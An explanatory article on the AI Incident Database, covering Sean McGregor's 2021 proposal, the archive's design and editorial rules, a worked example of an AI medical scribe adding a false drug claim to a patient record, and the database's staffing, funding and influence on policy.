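# The AI Incident Database: Sean McGregor's 2021 Proposal and What Became of It

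## What did McGregor propose in 2021, and why?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public, searchable archive of events in which an AI system played an important part in causing or nearly causing harm. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began it in 2018. The Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies and civil-society groups, launched it in November 2020. A few months later, McGregor explained why he thought the field needed such an archive and how he had built it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), a paper for the Innovative Applications of AI conference (IAAI).

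The archive groups reports into numbered incidents. A report is a single source document, most often a news article, and an incident is the event that one or more reports describe. One of McGregor's examples is Incident 72. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer at an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 72* page now lists 26 reports, including articles from *Haaretz* and the *Guardian* and a thread on a gaming forum.

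### A spreadsheet and some earlier lists

In 2018 members of the Partnership were discussing a taxonomy of AI failures, meaning a set of labels with rules for applying them, but they had no collection of failures to apply it to. McGregor knew of the databases that aviation authorities keep, and he recalled committing himself at a Partnership meeting to building "AI's version of the aviation database", in written comments for TechTalks' *The AI Incident Database wants to improve the safety of machine learning* (2021). Work started in late 2018, according to McGregor (2026) in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. The database began as "a humble spreadsheet", according to McGregor (2026) in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a slide talk for the US standards institute NIST.

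The same slides go through the names he rejected for the things in the spreadsheet. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out harm that somebody intended. "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" do not name events. "Catastrophe", "misuse", "recall" and "crash" are too specific. That left "incident", which is broad enough to cover both a swindler's deepfake and a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. (The 2021 paper uses the word without this explanation, and its title still speaks of "failures".)

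Others had been listing AI failures for years. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) includes a timeline of sixteen failures from 1959 to 2016. One entry, on a content filter that let unsuitable videos through to children on YouTube Kids, describes the same problem as the database's Incident 1. Their selection rules were narrower than McGregor's. They excluded hacking and other deliberate causes, and they listed only the first occurrence of each failure, although they noted that the same problems often recurred in later years. Such a list cannot document the repeated failures that McGregor wanted to prevent.

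Catherine Olsson, formerly of Google Brain, also kept a list, as did Patrick Hall in legal practice and Charlie Pownall in reputation management. All of them gave their material to the new archive, and Partnership on AI thanked them by name in its launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*. McGregor called such lists admirable but hard to use, because someone checking for problems with a particular technology had to page through links, and each list reflected its keeper's views.

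A research assistant, Sam Yoon, did much of the early collecting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, Yoon took links from Yampolskiy and Olsson, drew search terms from them, ran the terms through Google, and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results. The collection excluded hypothetical, purely academic or harmless items. Near the launch, McGregor gave the totals in The Batch's *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong* as 1,174 articles covering 77 incidents. TechTalks mistook the articles for incidents and credited the database with more than 1,000 incidents.

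### The argument

Governments and companies were putting AI systems into transport, law enforcement and hiring, and McGregor argued that even well-intentioned developers "fail to imagine what can go wrong" once a product leaves the laboratory. One reason, he told TechTalks, is that engineers usually understand how traditional software behaves, but nobody can completely describe or exhaustively test a modern machine-learning system, because its behaviour comes from its training data and can change in unintended ways as the data change.

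If foresight is that limited, developers have to rely on experience, including other people's. McGregor saw that practitioners had no formal way to learn about each other's mistakes. Each company therefore started from nothing, and he argued that companies kept making the same errors in design and deployment. An archive would prevent this repetition if developers could use it before a launch to find out "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system."

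McGregor also meant the database to be used for persuasion. Each incident has its own web address, which an employee can send to a reluctant manager. He wrote that once someone has listed the bad outcomes and passed the list around, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms".

McGregor's argument is weak where it asserts that companies repeat mistakes because they lack a shared memory. He gives no example of a company repeating another's failure because it didn't know about it. A company can also know about a harm and go ahead anyway, and the persuasion argument removes its excuse without changing its incentives. A year after the launch, the AI Incident Database's post *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* narrowed the claim somewhat. According to the post, more varied engineering teams could have avoided many incidents without a real-world precedent. The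 database was for the remaining "failures of imagination", and it was meant to ensure that they "can only happen once", which is a very high bar.

### What came from aviation and what from computer security

McGregor took his idea of a good record from aviation. The database of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) indexes each case by location, weather, severity, aircraft, operator and phase of flight, and adds a searchable narrative once investigators have finished. He argued that commercial flying owes much of its growing safety to analysing and archiving what went wrong, and cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. That figure comes from a personal blog, and McGregor attributes the fall to decades of improvement in safety systems and training, so it does not measure what the databases contributed.

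McGregor took the idea of numbering incidents from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which the MITRE Corporation maintains, gave each publicly disclosed security flaw a consistent identifier, and by the time of the paper it held 141,076 entries. Unlike the aviation database, which serves one industry, CVE serves every industry that runs software, as an AI archive would have to. Other people can also build on its identifiers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for example, attaches severity ratings to CVE numbers. McGregor thought AI lacked this kind of shared system of identifiers, and he gave every incident a permanent number that anyone could cite.

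The 2021 paper borrows the word "incident" from aviation but drops aviation's distinction between incidents and accidents. Under the US regulations in the eCFR, the government's online legal code, an aircraft accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage, while an incident is some other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". McGregor gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them first. Under the paper's own definition, an AI system must have "caused, or very nearly caused" real-world harm, so both fires would count as incidents. Readers from aviation who expect "incidents" to be the milder cases will therefore misread the database. The definition has since loosened. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident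 as an alleged event in which an AI system is "implicated", which requires less evidence than "caused".

### Four intended users

The paper describes four kinds of people who might search the archive, each with a worked example.

A product manager is planning a system that recommends videos to children. She finds Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and writes requirements for the technology, marketing and content moderation before her team builds anything.

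A risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation searches for "translate" and finds 40 reports, including one on the "good morning" arrest. The officer learns from them that, as of 2021, no technical fix could rule out such an error, but that clearly marking the text as a machine translation is one way to reduce the risk.

In the third example, an engineer building a self-driving car that recognises images can learn from an incident involving a different technology. In *Incident 36* of the AI Incident Database, a traffic camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo identified the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree, and she was shamed on a public screen for jaywalking. The camera had seen her picture in an advertisement on the side of a bus. A car could also mistake a picture of a person for a real one, so McGregor wanted the engineer's safety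 tests to include such cases. Of the four examples, this one best shows the value of a general archive, since a list confined to cars would not have included it.

Finally, researchers already wrote case studies of AI failures but had no way to track such failures across a whole population. A search for "policing" returned 14 distinct incidents that a scholar could cite, and the resulting paper could be added to the archive as another report. McGregor hoped this would help researchers show how the rate of such incidents changes over time. Calculating that rate, however, would also require knowing how much AI the police were using.

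Three of these four people work inside companies, and police forces do not appear among the users. McGregor draws a lesson for the social network from the translation case, but officers chose to arrest a man because of a machine translation, and the obvious lesson there is for police forces. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how people assign responsibility after AI harms, makes the related criticism that the database invites an emphasis on technical causes by adopting aviation's concern with failures of implementation. McGregor did write that aviation investigations cover human factors as well as technology, but his worked examples mostly end in a change to the product.

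### The 2021 design

Incident 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, contained 18 reports. McGregor had three reasons for collecting multiple reports on an incident. First, people disagreed about how far technology or human error was to blame for the crashes, and including several reports preserves that disagreement. Second, the number of reports roughly indicates public interest, since heavily covered incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational or both. Third, writers use different words, so having more reports makes a search more likely to find the incident.

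Users found incidents through the Discover application, which searched the full text of every report and updated the results with each keystroke. They could filter the results by publication, author, submitter or incident number. A second application, Submit, let anyone propose a link and checked it against the reports already in the archive. A leaderboard counted each submitter's contributions, which was meant to motivate volunteers by giving them credit.

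Most of the remaining pages were static, meaning the software built them in advance, each time developers changed the site, rather than for each visitor. Ranking the most common words in the archive, for example, requires reading every report, which would be slow and expensive to do on demand. Building that page in advance takes one database request. The site could therefore serve very large numbers of visitors for little money, which made sense for what McGregor called "the work product of a small team of individuals".

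The most unusual part of the proposal was its approach to classification. McGregor separated what he considered objective facts about a report (its title, source, author, dates and incident number) from judgements about what kind of event it describes. Any organisation could make those judgements using its own taxonomy, under its own name and without anyone else's agreement. There was no official scheme, and rival taxonomies would "compete for mindshare". In the paper's example, a civil-society group that cares about fairness writes a set of labels, documents them so that different people will apply them consistently, and classifies the incidents. A company's engineers can then filter their searches by those labels.

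Even an incident number, which looks like a plain fact, depends on somebody's judgement about which reports describe the same event. One of the 26 reports under Incident 72 is about a Kansas traffic stop in which a trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car. The stop was a separate event from Incident 72, in a different country and involving a different company's software.

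### A sponsor whose members disagreed

The database had no official classification scheme partly for political reasons. Corporate and non-profit members shared the Partnership's board, technology companies funded it, and McGregor wrote that its members' viewpoints were often "in diametric opposition to one another". Separate taxonomies avoided the need for a single classification that would have required members' consent or offended some of them. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) announced that July that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had produced the first complete taxonomy, and repeated that the database does not offer "one canonical source of truth".

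Naming an incident can be as contentious as classifying it. The 2021 paper identifies its incidents by number, without titles. "Facebook mistranslates greeting" and "Police arrest man over machine translation" would both be accurate names for Incident 72, but they imply that different parties are at fault. Editors now write titles, and the one for Incident 72 has Facebook as its subject. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets cautious rules for writing them.

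### How far the aviation comparison holds

McGregor recognized that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI for anything, so an AI archive has to take in technologies and failures that nobody anticipated. His flexible design suits that need well.

He said much less about evidence. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* explains that after a crash, investigators travel to the site, collect flight logs and maintenance records, interview people and try to determine the probable cause. AVweb's *NTSB Accident Investigations* lists their legal powers to question witnesses, enter facilities and examine the computer data of any party involved. US operators must always report accidents. No equivalent duty applied to AI when McGregor built the archive, so its collection notes describe the contents as "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the press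 or researchers to have covered.

Incident 72 shows how much this matters. According to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a man on suspicion of incitement and then released him. Further details came from *Haaretz*, whose report the police would neither confirm nor deny. Facebook apologised for the mistranslation. The record includes an annotator's guess about why the software made the error, which is that the Arabic dialect was "presumably" poorly represented in the training data. Twenty-six reports make it very likely that the arrest happened, but they are no substitute for an investigator with access to Facebook's system, and an engineer would learn little from them about how to prevent the next such error.

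The people who run the database have come to accept much of this. The November 2021 post conceded that the aviation and CVE databases rest on decades of investment and accumulated authority. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which had contributors from the database's present operator, reviewed more than 750 incidents and found uncertainty in incident reporting "unavoidable", including uncertainty about causes and the technical details of the systems involved. McGregor has since added that people in aviation report failures because they expect reporting to prevent a recurrence and not to get them punished, and that AI does not have this culture yet.

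The 2021 design works well for finding and citing precedents and for keeping rival accounts side by side. Its users more often learn that something can go wrong than why it did, which may be enough for a product manager but is probably too little for an engineer. The paper also does not test whether such warnings help prevent failures. McGregor reports the size of the collection and the speed of the search, and he mentions requests to collaborate from large accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and academics as early signs of adoption. He does not compare teams that consulted the archive with teams that did not, or identify a failure that somebody avoided by using it. The site had been public for about two months when he told TechTalks that "we are just starting to realize the benefits of the system".

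## How does a published story become an incident record?

Anyone can send the database a link, but an editor decides what to do with it. The editors follow the guide that Atherton and McGregor revised in October 2026, which separates evidence from summary. A report is evidence, so it keeps its original headline, author, date and text. Editors may remove adverts and cookie notices when they store it, but they may not paraphrase or tidy the prose. An incident ID is the database's own summary of an event, with a title, a date and a description that an editor writes.

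The database collects allegations that people have made in public, and its editors do not judge whether they are true. When editors list an AI system as implicated, they mean that it played an important part in the chain of events behind the alleged harm. They do not mean that it was the only cause, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a defect. Later reporting sometimes removes the grounds for including an event, for instance by showing that a forensic report was forged. Editors should then revise, reclassify or remove the record.

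Each incident record has four fields for who and what was involved. The first two name the developer that built or supplied the AI system and the deployer that used it in the event. The third lists the people, institutions or interests that were harmed or nearly harmed. The fourth lists the implicated systems, which can include ordinary technology through which the event happened, such as a social media platform. Editors can also attach responses, which are concrete actions someone took because of the incident, such as a recall or a refund.

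The archive classifies a hazard or weakness as an "issue" rather than an incident when nobody has yet tied it to a harmful or nearly harmful event. It uses "variant" for a separate incident that involves the same system as a known one and has substantially similar causes and harms.

### Five tests

A submission has to pass five tests to become an incident:

1. It describes a specific event.
2. An AI system is identifiable in it, even if nobody knows the exact model.
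3. That system helped to cause the event.
4. Somebody or something suffered harm, or came credibly close to it.
5. At least one source supports the essentials, well enough that an editor can express any doubt without speculating.

For the third test, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes employees' data through lax access controls. The company wanted the data for AI, but AI played no part in the leak, so editors exclude the event. They include a scam that relies on a deepfake, even if the software that made the deepfake worked as its developer intended.

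The but-for question works poorly when people would have done the same harm without the AI system. Suppose a screening program rejects the same women that a biased recruiter would have rejected. Read strictly, the question would exclude the program, although readers would expect to find such a system in the archive. Editors probably would include it, because Atherton and McGregor call the question "usually sufficient" and elsewhere in the guide treat consequential automated decisions about identifiable job applicants as incidents.

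Whether an event counts as near harm depends on whether someone or something outside the AI system prevented the damage. If a scammer clones a voice and a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer money, the event qualifies, provided that a source documents both the scam and the rescue. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power also belongs in the database, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. This rule keeps out many uneventful malfunctions, but it also means that the archive holds little evidence on how often built-in safeguards work.

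An event must cause some actual harm to count as an incident, though the threshold is fairly low. A chatbot's false answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error or an issue. If a lawyer's chatbot invents a court case in a private draft, it becomes an incident only when the lawyer files the invented case with a court, even if a correction follows. Service outages are excluded by default, no matter how many users complain, but an outage that interrupted emergency care would qualify.

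### Incident 1695

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let an AI scribe document her first appointment with a urologist. These tools transcribe consultations and turn them into notes or letters. After kidney-stone surgery in March, Green read in the urologist's letter to her family doctor that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. She complained, and the urologist apologised and corrected the correspondence. This account comes from Gefen (2026), *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, which is based largely on reporting by Australia's ABC.

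The event became Incident 1695 in September 2026, shortly before the current version of the guide came out. It passes most of the tests easily. It involves a specific letter about a specific patient, and the AI system is identifiable as a medical scribe, although Gefen does not name the product. An editor has Green's account and the urologist's written apology as evidence.

Causation is harder to establish. ABC's article states that the scribe made the claim up, but the urologist was less certain. She could not determine how the mushrooms had got into the letter, and thought the error seemed to come from "the dictation or transcription process". If she dictated the letter herself and something other than the scribe misheard her, the AI system may have had no part in it. The but-for question is only about what is probable, so the event still qualifies, but the wording should reflect the doubt.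 Green mainly blamed the lack of human involvement, since a proper review before the letter went out could have caught the mistake, but human error doesn't disqualify the event either.

The harm was distress and a false statement about illegal drug use in an official document. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that the statement could affect her case. Gefen reports no financial loss or wrong treatment. Neither is necessary under the guide, because even brief damage to someone's reputation can count as harm.

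Atherton and McGregor want an incident dated to the harmful event, which here would be the day the false claim entered the record or the letter. If no source gives that date, an editor looks for the earliest documented harm, then a formal step such as a complaint or lawsuit, then the first public report. The last resort is the publication date of the source that the editor used to create the incident record. Gefen mentions the March surgery but does not date the letter, so an editor who found nothing better would probably use 14 August 2026, when ABC published its story, and explain the choice in a note.

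An editor also writes a description of about 500 characters and a title, which incidents lacked in 2021. ABC's headline was "Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated". The AI Incident Database's title uses the words "AI Medical Scribe Reportedly Added False Psychedelic-Mushroom Use Claim" and identifies the medical record as that of "Australian Patient Rebecca Green". The editor left out the patient's devastation and added her country for readers unfamiliar with the case. "Reportedly" indicates doubt about whether the AI scribe caused the error. Under the guide, an editor may omit such words when a company admits an event or a court formally finds a violation, but must still call the wrongdoing "alleged" after a settlement without an admission.

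The title also names Green. The guide favours anonymity for people whose identity adds nothing, but allows names for those who come forward publicly to complain or warn others, as she did. Still, Green fought to get a drug claim removed from her medical record, and a permanent public archive now shows her name next to that claim, though with the word "false" attached.

The guide's rules would support these entries in the four fields:

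| Field | Entry for Green's case |
|---|---|
| Developer | The company that made the scribe, if a source names it; editors may not guess |
| Deployer | The urologist or her clinic, plus a general class such as doctors |
| Harmed party | Patients as a class, then Green by name |
| Implicated system | The product, if known, plus a general class such as AI medical scribes |

The general classes let a researcher find similar events at other clinics.

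Gefen's article describes the same event as ABC's, so it would go under Incident 1695 as a second report. If Green sued, the court filing would go there too, because a lawsuit is a later stage of the original event. The apology and the correction are responses. A new incident would require a new event, such as another patient finding a false record of a drug habit in her notes. If the same scribe had produced both errors in much the same way, the second incident would be a variant of the first. If nobody knew which scribe the second doctor used, editors would do better to link the two as related incidents.

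### Why editors added issues and variants

The original archive had no category for warnings about possible harm. Two years after the launch, submissions that did not qualify as incidents had piled up in the review queue. McGregor and colleagues gave three examples in a summary of their 2022 paper on incidents, issues and variants. One was a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy but had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned about deepfakes in internet relationships without giving a specific case. The third described research in which slight changes to street signs fooled machine-learning systems, a weakness that nobody had exploited. A product designer could learn from all three, so the editors created a category called issues and made it searchable alongside incidents.

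Repeated incidents were the other problem. The database had grown to slightly over 400 incidents by December 2022, and McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to make the curve of incidents "soon become vertical". A popular chatbot can make the same kind of mistake with thousands of people. The team decided to treat these repeats as variants. If editors collected many variants showing which inputs had led one system to do harm, developers could turn the collection into a safety test. The team planned to begin with bad generated text.

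Variants have a narrower role in the 2026 guide than that plan suggests. A variant must involve the same system as the original incident, and editors may still create a full incident if treating the event as a variant would obscure a distinct place, actor or response. Yet many sources don't identify the system. When a lawyer files invented citations and won't disclose which chatbot wrote them, an editor usually can't classify the case as a variant, even if it resembles earlier ones. AI medical scribes could raise the same difficulty. Gefen cites a survey by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners in which 40% of respondents regularly used one in November 2025, up from 22% in August 2024.

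### Taxonomies

A record's fields show what was involved in an event, but they do little to explain why it happened or how one harm compares with another. McGregor left those questions to taxonomies. The two most prominent now are Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which covers technical causes, and a harm taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which succeeded the center's 2021 taxonomy. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes both.

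The CSET scheme separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. Annotators found it hard to tell whether intangible harm had definitely occurred or only might have, and they disagreed with each other. Better definitions and examples reduced the disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience to the same story.

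With GMF, an annotator records what the system was for, what technique it used and what went wrong technically. For each label, the annotator copies out the supporting passage, gives a reason, and marks the label "known" or "potential". In Green's case, a transcription error would be a potential cause. GMF is of little use for deepfake scams, because the technology usually works properly and the person using it intends the harm.

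When the archive held over 750 incidents, 214 had CSET harm labels and 188 had GMF labels, so a search filtered by either scheme covered less than a third of the incidents.

The editors have also developed their own vocabulary. The guide prescribes standard terms for developers, deployers, systems and harmed interests, and it reserves "AI agent systems" for software that carries out consequential tasks in several steps, however it is marketed. The database still leaves causes and types of harm largely to outside taxonomies, but the editors' terms are a partial version of the official scheme that McGregor avoided in 2021, and applying them requires a judgement about what happened.

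### Problems that keep coming back

In the same paper, Kevin Paeth and four colleagues who had worked on the database or its taxonomies searched the roughly 750 incidents for cases that were hard to handle under their editing rules, and sorted them into four overlapping groups. Because they picked difficult cases and did not count them, the paper is a good account of what goes wrong in editing but doesn't show how often.

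Some events have no clear beginning or end. For example, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and the harm to families whose children went into foster care has no obvious end date. The paper leaves open whether this should be one incident or one for each family. Atherton and McGregor have since given editors a partial answer. Editors should date an ongoing episode from its first documented harm, and they can give a long campaign its own record alongside records for individual events within it, if those events are documented well enough to be useful separately.

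Other events happen repeatedly, and the reports don't give enough detail to tell them apart. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and such reports often group crashes together. Paeth's group recommended variants for repeated failures. For types of incident that need expert knowledge, it recommended specialist databases, such as one that collects only political deepfakes. Neither helps much if the sources don't describe each crash separately.

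A third group is harms to society that may not be visible in any one person. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election-fraud content to the users who most doubted that the election was legitimate. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. The editors chose to include such events, while admitting that they are hard to compare with others. Editors now follow a stricter guide and file statistical patterns without identifiable events as issues. An editor who received the YouTube story today might well file it as an issue too.

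Finally, some facts cannot be known. A company may not have kept logs, or a customer may have altered the system since. Answering the but-for question also requires knowing what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. Paeth and his colleagues therefore expect gaps to remain even if the law requires companies to report, and they recommend recording the uncertainty openly, as GMF does with its "known" and "potential" labels. Incident records have no such labels and instead express uncertainty through words like "reportedly" and the occasional editor's note, which are easier to overlook and much harder to count.

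### Letting software find the match

Before adding an incident, an editor has to check whether the database already has it. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could do part of this work. The study used an October 2024 snapshot of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. A language model converted each report's title and text, and each incident's title and description, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each report, the software then ranked the incidents by how closely their numbers matched the report's.

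The researchers trained the models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on 475 held-out items. The best model placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time and among its top ten 99.0% of the time. A standard keyword-based method placed it in the top three 58.4% of the time. The best model's top-three score fell to 77.2% when it used titles without descriptions, so the short summaries that editors now write are useful to software as well as to readers.

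These scores probably overstate how well the tool would work when a new story arrives. Editors write an incident's description from its reports, and some of those reports were in the test, so the software was sometimes matching an article with a summary of that same article. Every test report also belonged to an existing incident. In practice, an editor must first decide whether the event is new, and the tool ranks existing incidents even when none of them matches. For example, a report about a second patient with a false drug claim would look very much like Incident 1695 but describe a different event.

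Russo and colleagues also tested whether the model improves as the archive grows by adding training reports in chronological order. They describe steady improvement, but the top-three score rose from 92.1% to 94.0%, fell to 88.3%, and then recovered to 95.3%. They did not try the tool in the editors' work, which they suggest as a next step. Even so, a short list that usually includes the right incident would save an editor much searching.

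Atherton and McGregor accept AI assistance if a person checks it. They used generative AI themselves in researching and drafting the guide. An editor must open the source behind every citation, quotation, date or link that an AI tool supplies. If a tool finds no existing record of an event, the editor still has to check the incident list and search for likely names and aliases before treating the event as new. Editors must also confirm that the source itself calls an image or recording AI-generated, because a journalist may only have suspected it or relied on an unreliable detector. Finally, before publication, the editor rereads the title and description against the original report.

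## Who runs the database, and have companies and governments joined in?

The AI Incident Database's About page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. Both work for the Responsible AI Collaborative, a small nonprofit founded after McGregor published his 2021 paper. In June 2026, McGregor explained that the nonprofit's name was a signal that the work "was never meant to be a solo endeavor". He had expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. Eight years in, he wrote, this had not happened "in the way we hoped".

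### From the Partnership on AI to a separate nonprofit

In July 2021 the AI Incident Database's blog still described the archive as the Partnership on AI's. By March 2022 McGregor had founded a separate organisation for it, the Responsible AI Collaborative, which was advertising for its first staff (Responsible AI Collaborative, 2022). Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a profile compiled from tax data, gives 2023 as the year of formation. It also lists a tax return for 2022, so 2023 is probably when the tax authority approved the organisation's nonprofit status.

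Neither McGregor nor the Partnership seems to have explained publicly why the database left. The closest thing to an explanation is the job advert's remark that the database had formed the nonprofit "with a 5x expansion of funding". More money explains the hiring but not the separation, since the Partnership could have employed the same people. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that the disagreements among the Partnership's members that had shaped the database's design made independence attractive.

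The Collaborative reached full staffing on 12 July 2022, as Schwartz (2022) reported in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*. Eight people, some part-time, worked from California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam. Four built the website, and only Khoa Lam's job was entirely database editing. The executive director, Neama Dadkhahnikoo, was a longtime volunteer. According to an older copy of the AI Incident Database's About page, he did the work outside his job as a product manager at Google.

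McGregor then had a vote on the board, along with Patrick Hall, who had kept one of the early lists of failures, and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The three voting members are now Hall; Heather Frase, who heads the AI testing firm Veraitech; and Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University. McGregor and Toner have become emeritus members, a title that carries no power over the organisation. McGregor is still its executive director, and he also has a fellowship at Harvard and a research post at another AI safety organisation.

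### Growth, and how much of it depends on one editor

Reports and incidents have grown at different speeds:

| Date | Incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 77 | 1,174 |
| May 2023 | about 500 | over 2,500 |
| October 2024 | 815 | 3,805 |
| January 2025 | 874 | |
| October 2025 | about 1,200 | about 5,300 |
| May 2026 | | 6,173 |

The archive held about 15 reports per incident at launch, but between four and five by October 2025. Some decline was likely because the first incidents were famous. However, McGregor had wanted several reports on each incident so that readers could see where accounts disagreed, and readers have less to compare in many of the newer records.

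In mid-November 2026, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database's home page had the ID 1828. IDs give a rough idea of how fast editors are working, though they are not a count of incidents. Editors logged 101 IDs from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and 148 from May to July 2026. They added about 210 in the next three and a half months.

Atherton, the lead editor, finds most of the material and also does much of the editing. He has a doctorate in English and also teaches at Georgetown. According to the site's leaderboard in July 2026, he had submitted 902 new incidents and 3,336 reports, more than half of the archive's total in each case. Anonymous contributors came next for incidents, with 156 between them, and Lam, who no longer edits, had 93.

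Atherton's interests affect what the archive contains. While reading about AI-generated videos in Kosovo's 2026 election, he decided to search the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 new incident IDs that summer came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warned readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search preserved events that an English-speaking researcher would probably never have found, but nobody has done the same for most other small countries. The database would also slow down badly if Atherton left.

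### Who pays for it

Most of the new money in 2022 seems to have come from a single grant. Granted AI's *Responsible Ai Collaborative*, another profile based on tax data, lists $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation that year. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $100,000 to maintain the database. The Mozilla Foundation included McGregor in the 2023 cohort of its technology fund.

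Outsiders can't easily tell what the Collaborative spends. Its 2023 tax return, which the database's website links to, shows no revenue, expenses or employees. The likely explanation, which Granted AI quotes from the nonprofit's filings, is that another charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, acted as its fiscal sponsor and reported the expenses. This arrangement is common for small nonprofits.

In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute took over development of the website's code. The institute belongs to UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that grew out of the product-safety tester Underwriters Laboratories. The Responsible AI Collaborative kept control of the data under the partnership, which it announced in *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). The About page now describes all four engineers from the 2022 staff list as affiliated with the institute. McGregor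 also helped to start the institute, and Hammond founded a research centre that Underwriters Laboratories funds.

The website was cheap to host for about five years after its launch because its pages were mostly static, but then it became expensive to run. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the site had over 400,000 active users in 2025. In November 2025, the site sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole archive. The next month, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. McGregor wondered whether some of the new visitors were AI agents.

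McGregor doubts that philanthropists are the right people to pay for maintenance. He turned instead to companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, which benefit when their customers worry about AI failures. In January 2026 he announced a one-year sponsorship trial for a limited number of "independent AI safety and compliance organizations". Trustible (2026), which makes AI governance software, leads the first group and plans to build incident data into its product.

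Sponsors receive early and guaranteed access to the data, the chance to advertise the partnership, and "direct input into the development of the database". McGregor does not define this input. It could mean requesting a software feature, which would be harmless, or influencing which incidents the editors look for. Neither his announcement nor the About page contains a rule that keeps sponsors out of editorial decisions, or a procedure for an incident that involves a sponsor's client. There is some protection because the trial is for compliance firms rather than AI developers, the editing guide is public, and anyone can compare an incident's title with the original reports. But none of this would reveal an incident that editors had left out, so the Collaborative should publish such a rule before the trial becomes permanent.

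### Influence on governments

McGregor claims a large influence for the database. He says the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, built its common framework for reporting AI incidents "on foundations that we helped lay". That framework in turn prompted standards work at the European telecommunications body ETSI and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

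The OECD claim is plausible. McGregor and Frase both belong to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the Collaborative reports in its filings a partnership with the OECD's expert group on incident reporting. Their membership shows that they took part in the discussions, but not how much of the framework came from them. The OECD has also built an incident monitor that gathers events automatically from news articles. In November 2026 the OECD's website listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the highest ID in McGregor's archive. The OECD evidently agrees that AI incidents should be tracked, but it didn't adopt his method of having a person review and write up each one.

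McGregor (2022) told subscribers in *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments* that a draft handbook for the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had incorporated the database. NIST's website holds a submission in which the Partnership on AI recommended the database to the agency, as well as the slides McGregor presented at NIST's workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026. These two documents confirm that NIST heard the case for the database early and invited its founder back years later, but they are advice to NIST rather than decisions by it.

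No US agency runs a public AI incident database like the aviation one that inspired McGregor. In December 2025 the Future Society, a nonprofit, asked for one, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) listed the Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and a Stanford institute among the idea's supporters.

### McGregor's explanation

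Companies have the logs and the engineers, so they know the most about why their AI systems fail. McGregor thinks they keep this knowledge to themselves for legal reasons. To win damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a plaintiff must prove a harm, and an incident record is a written description of one. If someone sues, the company may have to hand that record over, and an honest analysis of what went wrong could become the best evidence against the company.

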